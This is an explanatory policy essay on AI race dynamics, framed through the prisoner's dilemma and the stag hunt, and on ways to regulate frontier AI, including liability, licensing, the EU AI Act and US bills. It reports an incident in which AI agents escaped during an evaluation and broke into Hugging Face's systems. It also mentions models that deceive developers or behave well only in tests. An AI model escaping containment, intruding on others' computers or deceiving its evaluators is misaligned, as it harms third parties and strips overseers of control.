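One company that doesn't fear losing control of AI can keep the others from holding back. If company A fears losing control and company B doesn't, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too. Companies also find it harder to trust that all their rivals will hold back when there are more of them. If a company has five rivals, each independently 85% likely to hold back, there is only a 44% chance that all five will. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find out how difficult it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

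*Verification*, meaning some way to check what rivals are doing, matters in both games, but for different reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs a penalty of more than 1 point to outweigh the gain from cheating, or more than 2 points if inspectors catch only half the cheats. The stag hunt needs no penalty, because each company will hold back once inspectors make it confident enough that the others are doing the same.

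### Handing the lead to careless rivals

Many people at AI companies respond to calls for restraint by saying that if careful developers stop, careless ones will take the lead. OpenAI has made a version of this argument. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the company described a September pause in training and testing its most capable models as coming "at a real competitive cost", and argued that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

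The stag hunt supports part of this. A company that is sure its rival will race gains nothing by staying behind. But the table leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the company that held back. If a disaster would take 20 points from A, and B has a 10% chance of losing control when racing alone, A loses 2 points on average even if it stays out. Joining the race would gain A a point, but it might also raise the risk, since each company would hurry. A should stay out if joining would push the risk from 10% to more than 15%.

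Joining the race could also lower the risk, if a careful company in the lead had time to spare for safety. Nobody has a good estimate of either effect. The argument also requires that the company really be more careful than its rivals, and most developers believe this about themselves, as OpenAI presumably did in June.

The reply is therefore a decent objection to stopping alone, but it works poorly against stopping together. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a line expressing the stag hunter's view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person has taken in the stakes.

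### What company heads asked for

On September 23, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do and to agree on common standards for testing them and for loss of control. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, concluded that the companies were right to say that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

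Such appeals don't show which game the companies think they are in, because a company would want rules for everyone whether it was frightened or only wanted to restrict its rivals. The rules the companies propose are better evidence of what they think.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. California's law already uses the same thresholds to define catastrophic risk. But a regulator would have to show that a model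 threatened harm on that scale before the harm happened, and may not have a test that could show it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. They didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules, and those details are what would change developers' incentives. Rivals that agree to delay a product might also need protection from competition law, which is another reason to involve governments.

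### States race too

Governments face similar incentives, with national power in place of profit. At the Security Council meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and promoted open-source models. Neither position gives either country more reason to trust that the other is holding back.

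President Trump's statements on AI have shifted. In June he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At the UN the following week, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

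His administration's policy has been more consistent than his statements. It has accepted checks on American companies as long as they are voluntary. On September 29, the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, the signers added deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

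This is more than the companies had promised before, and auditors could supply some of the assurance a stag hunt needs. But the auditors have no deadline, and each company hires its own. A rival would have to trust an auditor and standards that it had no say in choosing.

### Three instruments

Governments that want more than promises can make developers pay for harm, require an evaluation or license in advance, or ban the most dangerous systems.

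| Instrument | What it assumes about control | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Developers can keep control if carelessness costs them enough | Losses that no company can pay for, or that leave no working courts |
| Evaluation or licensing | Examiners can tell beforehand whether people will keep control | Models that behave well only in tests, and models that stay inside the company |
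| Prohibition | Nobody can yet assure control, but states can still control developers | Defining the banned system, and finding secret projects |

In September, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked governments to require licenses for both developing and releasing AI systems, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He also asked them to close their markets to companies that don't meet basic safety requirements, which could reach foreign developers that a country can't license. Suppose a developer earns four points by racing while its rival holds back, and three if both hold back. If losing market access took away more than one of the four points, the developer would do better to hold back.

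### Making developers pay

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue OpenAI over the breach of his company, although it looks like an easy case for liability. He instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what its agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for research on defenses, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over other matters, with claims including negligence, wrongful death and product liability (Fortune, 2026). Courts may learn something about AI from those suits, but the suits don't settle who pays when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers.

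A court would first consider *causation*, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Causation is simple to show here because OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke in. But Hugging Face could name a defendant only because OpenAI linked its own models to the attack. A less candid company might have left Hugging Face with nobody to sue. Proof would also be harder if several developers' agents had worked together, or if strangers had modified an open-weight model.

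A plaintiff claiming negligence must also show that the developer fell below the *standard of care*, the caution a reasonable developer would have used. OpenAI let its tests continue after the warnings in May and June. It later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some signals could have led to an earlier response (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The reference to hindsight matters because courts judge negligence by what a defendant should have known at the time, but OpenAI's staff already knew a good deal by late June. The company also already owned monitoring software that would probably have raised the alarm, so the precaution would have cost little.

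Even if no developer had an established way to run such tests, that wouldn't necessarily excuse OpenAI. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable.

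Delangue called the breach an unprecedented event and the first "autonomous agent cyberattack." Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test. The human-error explanation is more useful to a plaintiff, because it is easier to expect a company to foresee a badly isolated computer than an unprecedented event.

The largest problem is a loss too big for anyone to pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 million. Spending $2 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it for the world but not for the shareholders. Insurance doesn't fix this, because no insurer could pay $50 trillion either.

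The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes harm it can pay for, courts would add punitive damages if the same conduct had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. OpenAI would then owe Hugging Face much more than the cost of cleaning up. The remedy works only if small accidents happen first, someone sues over them, and a court can estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen.

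Regulators can act before a victim sues. In October, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is better suited to cases where a company misled customers about its safeguards than to cases where a company lost control of an experiment.

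### Examining models first

Licensing applies before harm occurs, so it avoids losses too large for anyone to pay. OpenAI advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Office of Sen. Blumenthal described a Senate framework from the same year that proposed an independent body to license developers only if they tested models and managed risks.

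Without reliable metrics for examiners to use, a license might show only that a model passed the tests available at the time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that an earlier federal draft relied on evaluation methods, loss-of-control metrics and certified assessors that didn't yet exist and would take years to build. The institute was especially worried that Congress would displace state laws before any of these were ready. The newer bills leave stronger state laws in place, which addresses that worry but not the one about metrics.

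Licensing before release also comes too late to prevent some accidents. The July agents, most of which ran on an unreleased model, escaped during an evaluation. A rule that required more testing without requiring secure tests might have made such an escape more likely.

### Models that never leave the company

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signers, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, must assess loss of control as one of four named risks.

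These duties apply only when a company places a model on the EU market. According to one of the Act's recitals, a model isn't on the market if a company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. On that basis, Constantin reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in July. The Act more clearly covers a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

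Signers of the code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That helps if the company plans to sell the model. But a company that kept its best system to itself could have the lightest European duties even if its agents were the most capable in the world.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

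Incident reporting rules also have gaps. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, before an incident counts as critical, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act, loss of control would count even without such harm, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Deception would count only outside a designed evaluation. The Hugging Face breach took place during one, so a lawyer could have argued that any deception involved did not count.

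### Forbidding superintelligence

Supporters of prohibition assume that nobody has a test to separate controllable from uncontrollable superintelligence, so their case doesn't depend on one. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to forbid something that comes earlier, so its sponsors can't avoid this sort of dispute.

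A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue. In the stag hunt, a country that feared losing control would accept a ban if it were confident others had stopped. Inspectors might find a large training run by its chips and electricity use. They would have more trouble finding a small data center where AI agents were improving algorithms, and better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for a forbidden system.

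Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That gives inspectors a more definite activity to look for, but they would have to decide how much AI help turns ordinary research into recursive self-improvement. If agents design, run and interpret each experiment but a person approves it, a company could say that humans were still doing the research.

### Where the American bills stand

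*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI without banning it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Distinctive feature | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers, with no binding federal safety standards | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan; not law |
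| MONITOR Act | Government approval required before release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff on December 3; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, testing before internal or external use | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition and a pause | Introduced in September; not law |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problems the July breach exposed. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that fits Hugging Face well. If courts read this as strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully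 automated AI research.

Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would not apply for 18 months. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. Evaluators would therefore start work on very different models from those the bill's sponsors had in mind.

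Congress hasn't moved quickly on AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when a new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
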